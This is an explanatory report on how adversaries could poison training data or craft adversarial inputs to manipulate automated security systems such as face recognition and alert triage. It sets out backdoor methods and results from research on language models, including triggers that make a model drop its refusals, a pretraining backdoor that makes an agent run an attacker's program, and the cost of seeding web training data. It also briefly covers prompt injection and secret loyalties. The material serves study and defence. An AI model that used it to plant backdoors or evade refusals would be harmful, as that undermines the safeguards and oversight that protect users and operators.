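# Can Adversaries Influence Automated Security Systems by Poisoning Their Data or Manipulating Their Inputs?

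## What is the argument that machines cannot be persuaded, and what does it leave open?

An automated security system is software or a machine that detects, ranks, decides or acts for a state's military, police, intelligence or border services, with or without a human approving each step. Examples include face-recognition cameras, filters that flag political posts, patrol robots, and programs that rank suspects or propose targets. A program that only recommends, while a human formally decides, is a decision-support system. Many of these systems use machine learning. Engineers give a program many labelled examples, rather than rules for telling one face from another, and let it adjust its internal numbers until its answers are mostly right. The result is called a model. Because a model's behaviour comes from data, a person who can alter that data, or alter what the finished model receives,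 can sometimes alter its behaviour. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning.

Students of protest and of coups come to the same systems with a different concern. They have long held that a government needs the cooperation of its soldiers, police and officials, and that its opponents can work on that cooperation. An adversary campaign is a sustained, organised effort by a state's opponent, foreign or domestic, armed or unarmed, to change what its security apparatus does. Much of that effort has gone into winning people over, and machines seem to take the target away. In steps, the argument runs:

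1. Rulers depend on people who carry out their orders.
2. Campaigns against rulers succeed partly by causing loyalty shifts, that is, moves by soldiers, police or officials from obeying a government to shirking, refusing or joining its opponents.
3. Machines have no loyalty to shift.
4. So a ruler who gives the work of those people to machines removes this check.

### Rulers and the people who obey them

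Most of this argument is more than fifty years old. In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Arendt (1969) repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones within a very few years. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with a passage from her *On Violence*, where she held that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She made an exception only for robot soldiers, because they might let one man kill anyone he liked by pushing a button.

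In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, the Harvard political scientist Chenoweth (2025) calls the groups concerned "pillars of support": the armed forces and police, business elites, state media, and civil servants. Chenoweth gives Serbia in 2000 as an example of one of these groups withdrawing its support. Slobodan Milošević had tried to steal an election, crowds filled the square in front of parliament, and the police received an order to fire. They pretended not to hear it. Activists with stolen walkie-talkies had also heard the order, and when the police did not fire, they understood that they had won.

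### What the defection studies show

Researchers have tried to measure the second premise. *Interacting with Security Forces* (Nennstiel 2025), a review of work on disobedience among soldiers and police, cites Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 analysis of 80 nonviolent campaigns, which found that major defections raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60 percent. This is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way. Soldiers who think a movement is about to win have good reason to join it, so a strong campaign may produce defections as well as benefit from them. Nennstiel also rejects the stronger claim by some scholars that a nonviolent campaign cannot succeed without defections. Some campaigns have succeeded without them, so the premise needs the word "partly".

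Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that earlier results on disloyalty were mixed because researchers had grouped very different acts together. When they separated the acts, they found that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to set off large-scale loyalty shifts, but only of certain types: shirking, speaking up for the opposition or against the regime, and withdrawing support from the regime. Desertion and side-switching are more likely when the campaign is violent. They explain that repressing a crowd, fighting an armed enemy and leaving the force have different consequences for a soldier, and that the opponent's strategy changes those consequences. A soldier who wants out of a civil war may have an escape route and a rebel army to receive him. A riot policeman facing a crowd has neither, but he can act slowly or pretend not to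 hear orders. Dahl (2023), presenting the same line of work at a seminar, cautioned that the link with nonviolent strategy holds for large-scale shifts but disappears in measures that ignore size.

So the premise survives in a narrower form. Unarmed movements mostly get inaction and open dissent from security forces, while troops who change sides are more typical of armed conflict. This matters for what follows because a machine can also fail to act, by mistake. The studies cannot show what automation does. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that, as its title indicates, ends too early for that.

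The check was already weakening without machines. By Chenoweth's count, nonviolent campaigns to topple a regime or win independence have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones over the past 125 years, but the success rates of both have fallen, and that of nonviolent campaigns has fallen especially fast in the last ten years. Rulers have studied defection and act to prevent it, and replacing soldiers with machines would be another way to do so. They teach recruits that peaceful protesters work for a foreign enemy. They pay off their inner circle, purge people they doubt, jail or execute the disloyal, and give the dirtiest work to men in plain clothes. They also split their forces so that one unit's defection does not spread to the rest. But according to the Peace Science Digest, forces divided to guard against coups are more likely to defect, while forces divided for specialisation are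 less likely to.

### Why a machine looks like the perfect subordinate

The third premise is so plausible because the causes of loyalty shifts don't apply to a machine such as a camera, which has no social ties and can't be offered an amnesty. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) identified ten factors that help or hinder mutiny. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026), an advocacy article that draws on the research, names fear, moral discomfort, economic self-interest and guesses about what colleagues will do. Police are also less willing to shoot people in their own communities, and the article suggests that this is partly why so many of the immigration agents deployed in Minneapolis came from distant states.

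In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the law professor Tokson (2025) contrasts automated systems with a soldier who backed down in Seoul. In 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed the soldier's rifle, and he pulled it free and pointed it at her. She asked whether he was not ashamed of himself, and he backed down. Tokson argues that an automated system would feel no shame and would do as ordered, and that it would not leak documents to a journalist. Some soldiers also hold back out of conscience, without an opponent persuading them. Automation would remove that restraint too, and an opponent's skill at fooling machines would not restore it.

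Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives the fullest statement of the automation premise in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper argues that even dictators now rely on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a broad workforce for the economy. Sufficiently capable AI could take over those jobs and obey one person, so a head of state would no longer have to earn or keep anyone's allegiance. Strikes and civil disobedience might also become less effective. The argument concerns systems much more capable than those of April 2025, deployed inside governments and armies, and it does not assume that machines will serve a leader by default. In one scenario, officials in a hurry buy military robots that engineers have trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Whether such a robot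 refuses an illegal order depends on what people decided, or failed to decide, when designing it.

"Loyalty" in this argument thus means obedience that engineers have built in. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that if machine loyalty is only simulated, a regime cannot rely on it either. If an autonomous system acts against the state, the state cannot appeal to its patriotism or punish it. The paper concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. This is a conjecture about future systems that no deployment yet supports, but the logic is sound as far as it goes, because rulers as well as their opponents lose a means of influence when machines have no loyalty.

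The Hannah Arendt Center concedes that drones still need people to build, program and maintain them, but adds that an electrician will find it far easier to justify his job in a violent state than a secret policeman will.

### Persuading, deceiving, corrupting, disabling

Opponents might still be able to influence machines that cannot be persuaded. The argument rules this out only if persuasion is the only way to change what a security apparatus does, which was false even when the apparatus was all human. Armies have long fooled sentries, planted spies and cut telegraph wires. Forethought avoids this mistake and counts the hacking of military systems among the routes to a coup, along with secret loyalties, which are concealed dispositions in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent owner.

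A camera at a road checkpoint might photograph each driver so that a model can compare the face with a watchlist. A match alerts a guard, who stops the car. An opposition movement might want an organiser whose face is on the list to get through.

Persuading means changing what someone is willing to do by giving reasons or incentives. The organiser's friends can try this on the guard. On the camera they cannot, because the model computes how alike two faces are and no argument enters into the sum. (With systems built on language models, which take in sentences, the line is less clear.)

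Deceiving a system means giving it misleading input without changing the system itself. The organiser wears something that disrupts the comparison, and the model returns no match even though every component has worked as specified.

Corrupting means changing the system itself so that it returns a wrong answer to an accurate picture. Somebody tampers with the model or its training photographs, or replaces the organiser's portrait on the watchlist. The organiser can then drive through with her face uncovered without being recognised.

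Disabling a system means stopping it from doing its job at all. An attacker can do this by painting over the lens, cutting a cable, or causing so many false alerts that the guards stop looking at them.

Deceiving, corrupting and disabling a system differ in how long they last and whether anyone notices. Deception has to succeed again at every checkpoint. Corruption can keep working until someone finds it or the engineers retrain the model without it. Disabling is usually obvious, at least when the screen goes dark. The guard then goes back to checking papers by hand, so the decision returns to a person the organiser's friends can try to persuade.

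### The path from data to action

Each kind of influence requires access to some stage of the process. There are several stages between storing the first photograph in an archive and holding a car at the barrier, and an opponent may be able to reach some but not others.

| Stage | At the checkpoint | Where an opponent can intervene | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | The agency or its supplier gathers faces and labels | Add or alter images or labels | Corrupting |
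| Training | Engineers fit a model to the data | Alter the training code | Corrupting |
| Model | The finished model runs beside a watchlist | Replace the model or edit the list | Corrupting |
| Live input | The camera photographs a driver | Change what the camera records, or block it | Deceiving or disabling |
| Output | A score above a set threshold raises an alert | Suppress, forge or flood alerts | Deceiving or disabling |
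| Action | A guard stops the car, or a barrier stays down | Win over or mislead the guard; jam the barrier | Persuading, deceiving or disabling |

If the agency retrains its model on last year's camera recordings, what drivers did in front of the cameras also becomes training data. When people coordinate changes to their own data to steer a system that learns from it, researchers call this algorithmic collective action.

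The standard vocabulary for attacks along this path comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks first by when they happen, and poisoning attacks happen in training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. At the checkpoint, this might be a model that recognises everyone correctly except people wearing a certain badge. This kind of backdoor is unusually demanding because the attacker has to reach the training data beforehand and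 the live input afterwards.

Evasion attacks happen after training and do not change the model. The attacker changes the model's input to cause an error, often using an adversarial example, which is an input altered by calculation to produce that error, sometimes so slightly that a human sees no difference. Vassilev and colleagues cite an early physical case in which researchers printed spectacle frames that caused face-recognition systems to miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else.

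Prompt injection is an attack on systems built on language models. An attacker places text in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an intercepted message, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues classify it with attacks on generative AI, which produces text or images, rather than with attacks on predictive systems like the checkpoint camera.

Spam filters and similar security programs have had active opponents from the start. Researchers had shown by 2004 that spam filters could be evaded, and the first poisoning attacks that the taxonomy records, from 2006 and 2008, targeted computer-worm signature generators and spam filters, not face recognition.

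The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves conventional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platforms that host a model, to other classifications. This exclusion matters to readers interested in states, because someone who breaks into the agency's server and deletes a name from the watchlist corrupts the checkpoint without using adversarial machine learning.

### What the attacker knows and wants

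How hard an attack is depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model design. Researchers assume this to test systems against the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a defence the attacker knows about. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which is called query access. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

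Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and note that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That many queries may be feasible against an online service open to anyone. They are impractical at this checkpoint, where each query means driving through with a slightly altered face and a failed one may end in arrest. An attacker can instead develop the attack on a substitute model and use it against the real one, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. How well this works against a particular state's system depends on how closely the substitute resembles it. If the state bought a commercial product that others can also buy, the attacker could practise in private.

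The taxonomy divides attackers' aims into integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. In an integrity violation, the attacker wants a chosen error. This may be a false negative, in which the system misses something it should have flagged, as with the organiser at the checkpoint, or a false positive, in which it flags something harmless, such as a loyal official whom the opposition wants detained. In an availability breakdown, the attacker wants to make the system too slow or unreliable for its owner to use. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data. This does not directly change what happens at the checkpoint, but it can give a black-box attacker some of the knowledge that a white-box attacker has.

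### Systems in use, and the people still in them

States already use much of this equipment. Tokson reports that analysts estimate more than half of the world's surveillance cameras are in China, many of them with face recognition. Police departments in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and hundreds of other American agencies also use face recognition, and have made wrongful arrests based on it. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe street cameras in Iran that look for women without the compulsory hijab, and a Moscow metro system that identified a man who had staged a solo protest in 2019.

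In most of these cases a person decides whether to act on the system's output. The Chinese patrol robots that Tokson describes scan for wanted people and follow a match until the police arrive. In the United States, officers rather than cameras make the arrests. Forethought wrote in 2025 that designers build military AI exclusively to follow instructions and that human operators are responsible for its legality, but this gives little indication of how closely operators check each recommendation. There are exceptions, such as some Chinese police robots that knock suspects over or fire nets at them. China's Health Code also imposed restrictions automatically during the pandemic, giving each citizen a colour that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. People still had control over the codes, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned those of bank depositors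 red to keep them from a protest.

False alarms are a practical reason to keep humans in the chain. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 percent of the time. It would catch most of the ten, but it would also flag roughly 10,000 innocent people. Either the police would act on every alert, which would be politically damaging, or somebody would have to check them, which would create a bottleneck and lose the speed that made automation attractive. This explains why humans are in the chain now, but a government may later decide to accept the errors.

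Iran shows that the fourth step of the argument is still far from describing a real state. The cameras did not stop women from going unveiled or millions of people from protesting in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by firing live ammunition at protesters, and the death toll may have passed thirty thousand. It needed men willing to shoot, and it brought in foreign militias, whose members had few ties to the crowds.

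## How does poisoned training data change what a security system does?

Suppose a border agency runs a program that gives every traveller a suspicion score and sounds an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The program uses past cases to set the threshold halfway between the average score of cases that officers labelled harmless and the average score of those they labelled hostile. If harmless cases average 2 and hostile ones average 8, the alarm sounds for scores above 5.

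An opponent then secretly adds 25 false records, each with a score of 10 and the label "harmless", to the 100 genuine harmless ones. The program itself is unaltered and calculates correctly, so at the next update the harmless average rises to 3.6 and the threshold to 5.8. Officers now let through a traveller who scores 5.5, whom they would have stopped the day before.

The opponent has not gained much. A typical hostile case, which scores 8, still sets off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 7 would take 100 false records, as many as there are genuine ones, and a clerk who looked through the archive would wonder why so many harmless people had scored 10. A bigger archive also protects the agency, since with 1,000 genuine harmless records the same 25 false records would raise the threshold only to about 5.1. The detector also cannot make exceptions, so if it lets the opponent's courier through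 at 5.5, it lets through everyone else who scores 5.5. Large models can learn exceptions, and experiments since 2025 suggest that a bigger archive does not always protect them.

### The attacker's problem

In general form, poisoning is one optimisation problem nested inside another. Let D be the genuine data, P the poison, and θ the numbers that training adjusts. The defender trains on everything and obtains

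θ*(P) = the θ that minimises the training error on D and P together.

The attacker may add at most k records, and chooses P to

maximise A(θ*(P)),

where A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. In the border example θ is the threshold, P is the 25 false records, and A is 1 if a score of 5.5 passes and 0 if it does not.

The problem is hard because it is nested. The poison affects the system only through the defender's training, so the only sure way to judge a candidate P is to train on it. This takes one line of arithmetic for the threshold but a complete training run for a large model, so attackers of large models build P by rules of thumb and test it on a smaller model. They also have to guess at D and the training method. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that many published attacks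 assume knowledge of the victim's training procedure, which lets the experimenters check that the poison works. An outsider attacking an intelligence agency would rarely have that knowledge.

### Wrong labels, right labels and triggers

The simplest way to poison training data is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on training examples, for instance by marking hostile cases as harmless. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), this makes the model worse overall, so a routine accuracy test has a fair chance of revealing it.

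Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of general damage in language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the fraction ε of corrupted text, and compared how well each predicted clean text. The loss of quality was roughly C·εᵃ, where C and a were fitted to the runs and drifted with model size and training length. If the training error varies smoothly with ε, the exponent a should normally be 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal, so a learner that discounts them to resist poison also loses signal. In a simplified model, they show that this trade-off gives exponents below 2. If the same happens in real language models, which they offer only as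 a hypothesis, small amounts of poison do more damage than an exponent of 2 would imply.

Poisoned data can also carry correct labels, which makes it harder for a human reviewer to spot. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) gives a military example using MSTAR, a public American collection of radar images of tanks, personnel carriers and other vehicles. The experimenters added background speckle that varied with the class of vehicle, and left the centre of the picture, where the vehicle is, unchanged. A model trained on such images can reduce its error by learning the background instead of the tank, and it may then fail when the tank appears against a different background.

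A backdoor combines a changed input with a changed label. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests a deliberately simple version. The experimenters selected 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training pictures, put a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each, and changed the label to one fixed class. The pictures came from all the other classes, so only the square explains the new label, and the model reduces its error by connecting the two. In pictures without the square, the ordinary features still predict the right answer, so the model keeps using them.

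A backdoored model can pass an ordinary test because testers count its mistakes on clean pictures they held back, and none of those pictures has the square that triggers the backdoor. The experimenters could measure the backdoor because they knew the trigger and could stamp it on a second copy of the test set. An agency that suspects a backdoor would have to guess which mark, word or combination of these the attacker picked.

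Fendley and colleagues also describe attacks that work without stamping the live input. The attacker relabels training examples that already share a feature, such as a name. In the checkpoint example, if the attacker can mislabel enough photographs of the organiser, her own face can serve as the trigger, and she doesn't need to wear a badge or carry anything.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

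Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune them on smaller, chosen datasets so that they follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Until 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, often 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. Larger models are trained on more text, so the larger the model, the less plausible such an attacker becomes.

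*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

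Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. The team gave every model 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the writing was visibly damaged.

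The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the model had trained on in between.

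The opposite happened at the border agency, where extra genuine records diluted the poison. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the data for a model of fixed size also made little difference. A likelier reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so even a billion ordinary sentences contain almost nothing to contradict what the model learned about it. In the border archive, every genuine record pulls the average back towards 2.

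The team also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, teaching it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and again the number of poisoned examples largely decided the outcome. In the fine-tuning runs, they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack required. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The poisoned Llama models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing.

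These results do not show that 250 web pages can compromise a state's analysis software. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, 13 billion parameters is modest by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that follows in practice. Anthropic adds, in its own account of the study, that getting any chosen document into the training data is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

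### From gibberish to actions

A test from October 2026 suggests that the figure of 250, which reviews now cite as a general finding about poisoning, does not carry over to more useful attacks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data and turned each into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. All the later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on examples, then preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, and finally practice on command-line tasks with automatic marking.

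With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, the backdoor survived all of it. The more successful trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths would normally appear on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to place anything there. Given a request with such a path, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of requests, and on a single try for 50.9 percent. A rare string planted in the surrounding text was much less effective, with rates of 10.5 percent in 32 tries and 1.8 percent in one. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5 against 58.3 percent at the largest size), and they almost never issued the command without the trigger.

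But 0.1 percent here meant roughly half a million documents. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every model size. Results at other counts were erratic. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, Hu and colleagues recorded success rates of 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. These were single runs, and even the main experiments varied widely between repeats, but the results did not show the consistency across model sizes seen with the gibberish backdoor. The experiment does not show whether 250 documents were too few to train an action into the model or whether the clean training afterwards removed it.

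In the main experiments, the attack's success rate for the file path rose with model size, from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 percent and then 92.7 percent at 4 billion. This is worrying because the models that governments buy are far larger. But three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and nobody has published a similar test near that scale.

Other studies differ on whether later training removes a backdoor, perhaps partly because clean training doesn't always target the behaviour that the backdoor changes. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning planted a trigger phrase that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and clean preference training on harmlessness then disabled the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency,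 describes an earlier study that poisoned 0.1 percent of the training data. Nonsense output, false beliefs and the leaking of hidden prompts all persisted after later training, but compliance with harmful requests, which safety training addresses directly, was less persistent.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one poisoned reasoning model on clean data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81 to 80 percent. In a smaller model, two rounds of preference training lowered the success rate from 60 to 51 percent, but they also cut the model's score on a mathematics test from 63.8 to 51.2 percent, a loss that a defender might not accept.

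### Getting into web data

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter data collections that many developers use. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a listed domain has expired, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures from the same address. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of reaching 0.01 percent of one such collection, LAION-400M, at about $60. That is about 40,000 of its 400 million entries. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia. Editors revert false changes, so a change enters a training set only if someone copies the encyclopedia before it is reverted.

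Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a humbler route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated the comments instead of posting any, and followed them through the steps that turn web pages into training text:

- Of 181,857 pages in a large public web archive, 3.4 percent had comments.
- When software extracted the text of those pages, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments came through.
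- Filters for layout, language and quality then kept 5.5 percent of the pages.

Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13 percent, or one success for about every 750 pages chosen at random from the archive. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated posting could manage. Placing the half million documents behind Hu and colleagues' strongest result would, by the same rough arithmetic, require trying nearly 400 million pages. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's sites, failed completely because the extraction software never picked them up.

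Comments that got into the training data had a measurable effect, though not a very durable one. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger, and the models came to prefer the favoured name. Clean instruction training then removed much of this preference. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. Larger models therefore retained less of the effect, whereas in the experiments by Hu and colleagues they retained more. Both results may be right, since a general preference is different from a triggered command, but together they show that bigger models are not always easier to poison.

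Poisoning web data is a slow and indirect way to attack a particular state. The attacker has to publish before the crawl, then wait while a developer filters the text, trains a model and sells it, and an agency puts it to use, without knowing which agency will buy which model, or when. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) still considers the threat serious because governments increasingly rely on data and models that they do not control. Hershkovitz argues that it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, and its effects can then lie dormant until a crisis. The Russian-linked Pravda network may already have left such material.

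Poisoned data can affect some systems without retraining. Some language models look up documents in a database when they receive a question, and a false document there takes effect as soon as the model retrieves it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five planted documents for each question.

### Operational records

A model is easier to target when an agency fine-tunes it on its own records. For example, a spam filter that learns from incoming mail learns from whatever people send it, and spam filters were already a poisoning target in 2008. An intrusion detector that retrains on network traffic is exposed in the same way, as are the checkpoint cameras if their recordings become training data. In that case, ordinary citizens acting together might also be able to influence the system.

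However, the sender usually controls only the record, and someone else labels it. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) describes how a record can be mislabeled without an accomplice. An attacker puts a trigger into the traffic that sensors record. The agency's staff then clean and label the data, and they mark the records containing the trigger as benign because they see nothing suspicious in them.

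In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) examined how poisoned training data would affect a program that sorts security alerts at a critical-infrastructure operator. They built 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 of them benign, and added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, labeled "benign". They then fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on this data. Both scored 82.7 percent on the ordinary validation set, up from 17 or 18 percent before fine-tuning, but both dismissed every malicious alert from Alice.

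Karlsen and Eilertsen call this a perfect backdoor, but their figures could also mean that the poisoned models labelled every alert benign. About 85 percent of the alerts were benign, so a model that did this would score about 85 percent. The poisoned models scored 82.7 percent. The untuned Qwen model, which never called one of Alice's alerts benign, scored 17.3 percent, and the two scores add up to exactly 100. That would happen if the untuned model labelled every alert malicious and the poisoned models labelled every alert benign. The paper gives no separate figure for malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the poisoned models dismissed those too. A detector that dismisses every alert is useless, but an operator would notice it much sooner than one that dismisses only a single user's alerts. Even the Qwen model fine-tuned on clean data dismissed 71 percent of Alice's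 malicious alerts.

Souly and colleagues provide better evidence that a small number of poisoned examples is enough in fine-tuning, as does *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of agents that use software tools. In one setting, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 made the attack succeed about 1 percent of the time, and the success rate then climbed quickly. The poisoned agents did their normal work as well as clean ones. The study also covers attackers who cannot reach the dataset and instead tamper with the environment in which the developer records examples. Opponents of a surveillance system are often in this position, because they cannot access the stored footage but can walk past the camera.

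The attack still depends on how often the agency retrains its model. If the agency retrains every night, poisoned data takes effect within a day, but so does the next correction. If it bought a trained model and has never updated it, nothing people do in front of the cameras will change what the model has learned.

### Closed military datasets

*AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on poisoned object detectors for military use, dismisses much of the academic literature on image poisoning as unrealistic for this setting. Many attacks assume that someone can add invisible noise to the stored images. Armed forces can keep their training data off the internet and limit who handles it, and strict security around the data and the cameras should prevent such tampering. The paper considers visible patches more plausible. Such a patch might affect whether an object detector finds a vehicle or how it classifies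 the vehicle.

These datasets may not be fully closed in practice. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* notes that well-labelled military data is scarce. A force may therefore train on open data or adapt a model that somebody else trained on a different collection, and any poisoning in that data or model can carry over. Outsiders who cannot exploit that dependence need an insider or a supplier, or have to change what the sensors record. For example, an opponent who paints a mark on vehicles that a drone will film can get the mark into a closed dataset without access to a computer, but cannot control how an analyst labels the images or whether anyone trains on them.

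## How can a sensor or classifier be fooled without touching its training?

An opponent who cannot get at a model's training data can still change what the finished model receives. Such an evasion attack takes effect as soon as the altered input reaches the sensor, whether or not the agency ever retrains. It is also easier to calculate than poison, because the model's parameters θ stay fixed. For an input x with the correct answer y, the attacker looks for the change η that

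maximises J(θ, x + η, y), with no feature changed by more than ε.

J is the model's error, and a feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The limit ε keeps the change small enough to escape notice. An attacker with a copy of the model can test a change immediately, without retraining the model.

### Many small changes in the same direction

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, the simplest kind, to show how tiny changes add up. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a camera's model takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and reports a person if the score is above 0. The weights average 0.01 in size, and some are positive and some negative.

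The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002 on average. But they all lower it, so for n features with an average weight of size m, the total is

ε × m × n = 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.

A picture's score drops from 1.5 to −0.5, and the model no longer detects a person. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, so a guard looking at the screen would see the same person as before.

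If the attacker had brightened and darkened pixels at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. With weights of roughly equal size, the total would typically be about 0.02, a hundred times smaller. A model can therefore handle rain and grainy pictures well and still fail against an attacker who has calculated whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

Modern image models are deep networks, which are not linear. To fool them, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a slight change in each pixel, and shifted every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. One network misread 89.4 percent of the handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

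Later work has challenged that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response has more bends between a picture and its altered version than in a random direction. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews a rival account, in which models rely on features that help predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model. The method built on it also works on deep networks, but researchers still disagree about why.

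### Attacking a model from outside

Few opponents will have a copy of the state's model, so most would have to compute the attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers to the real one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task converge on similar weights. A competing explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features.

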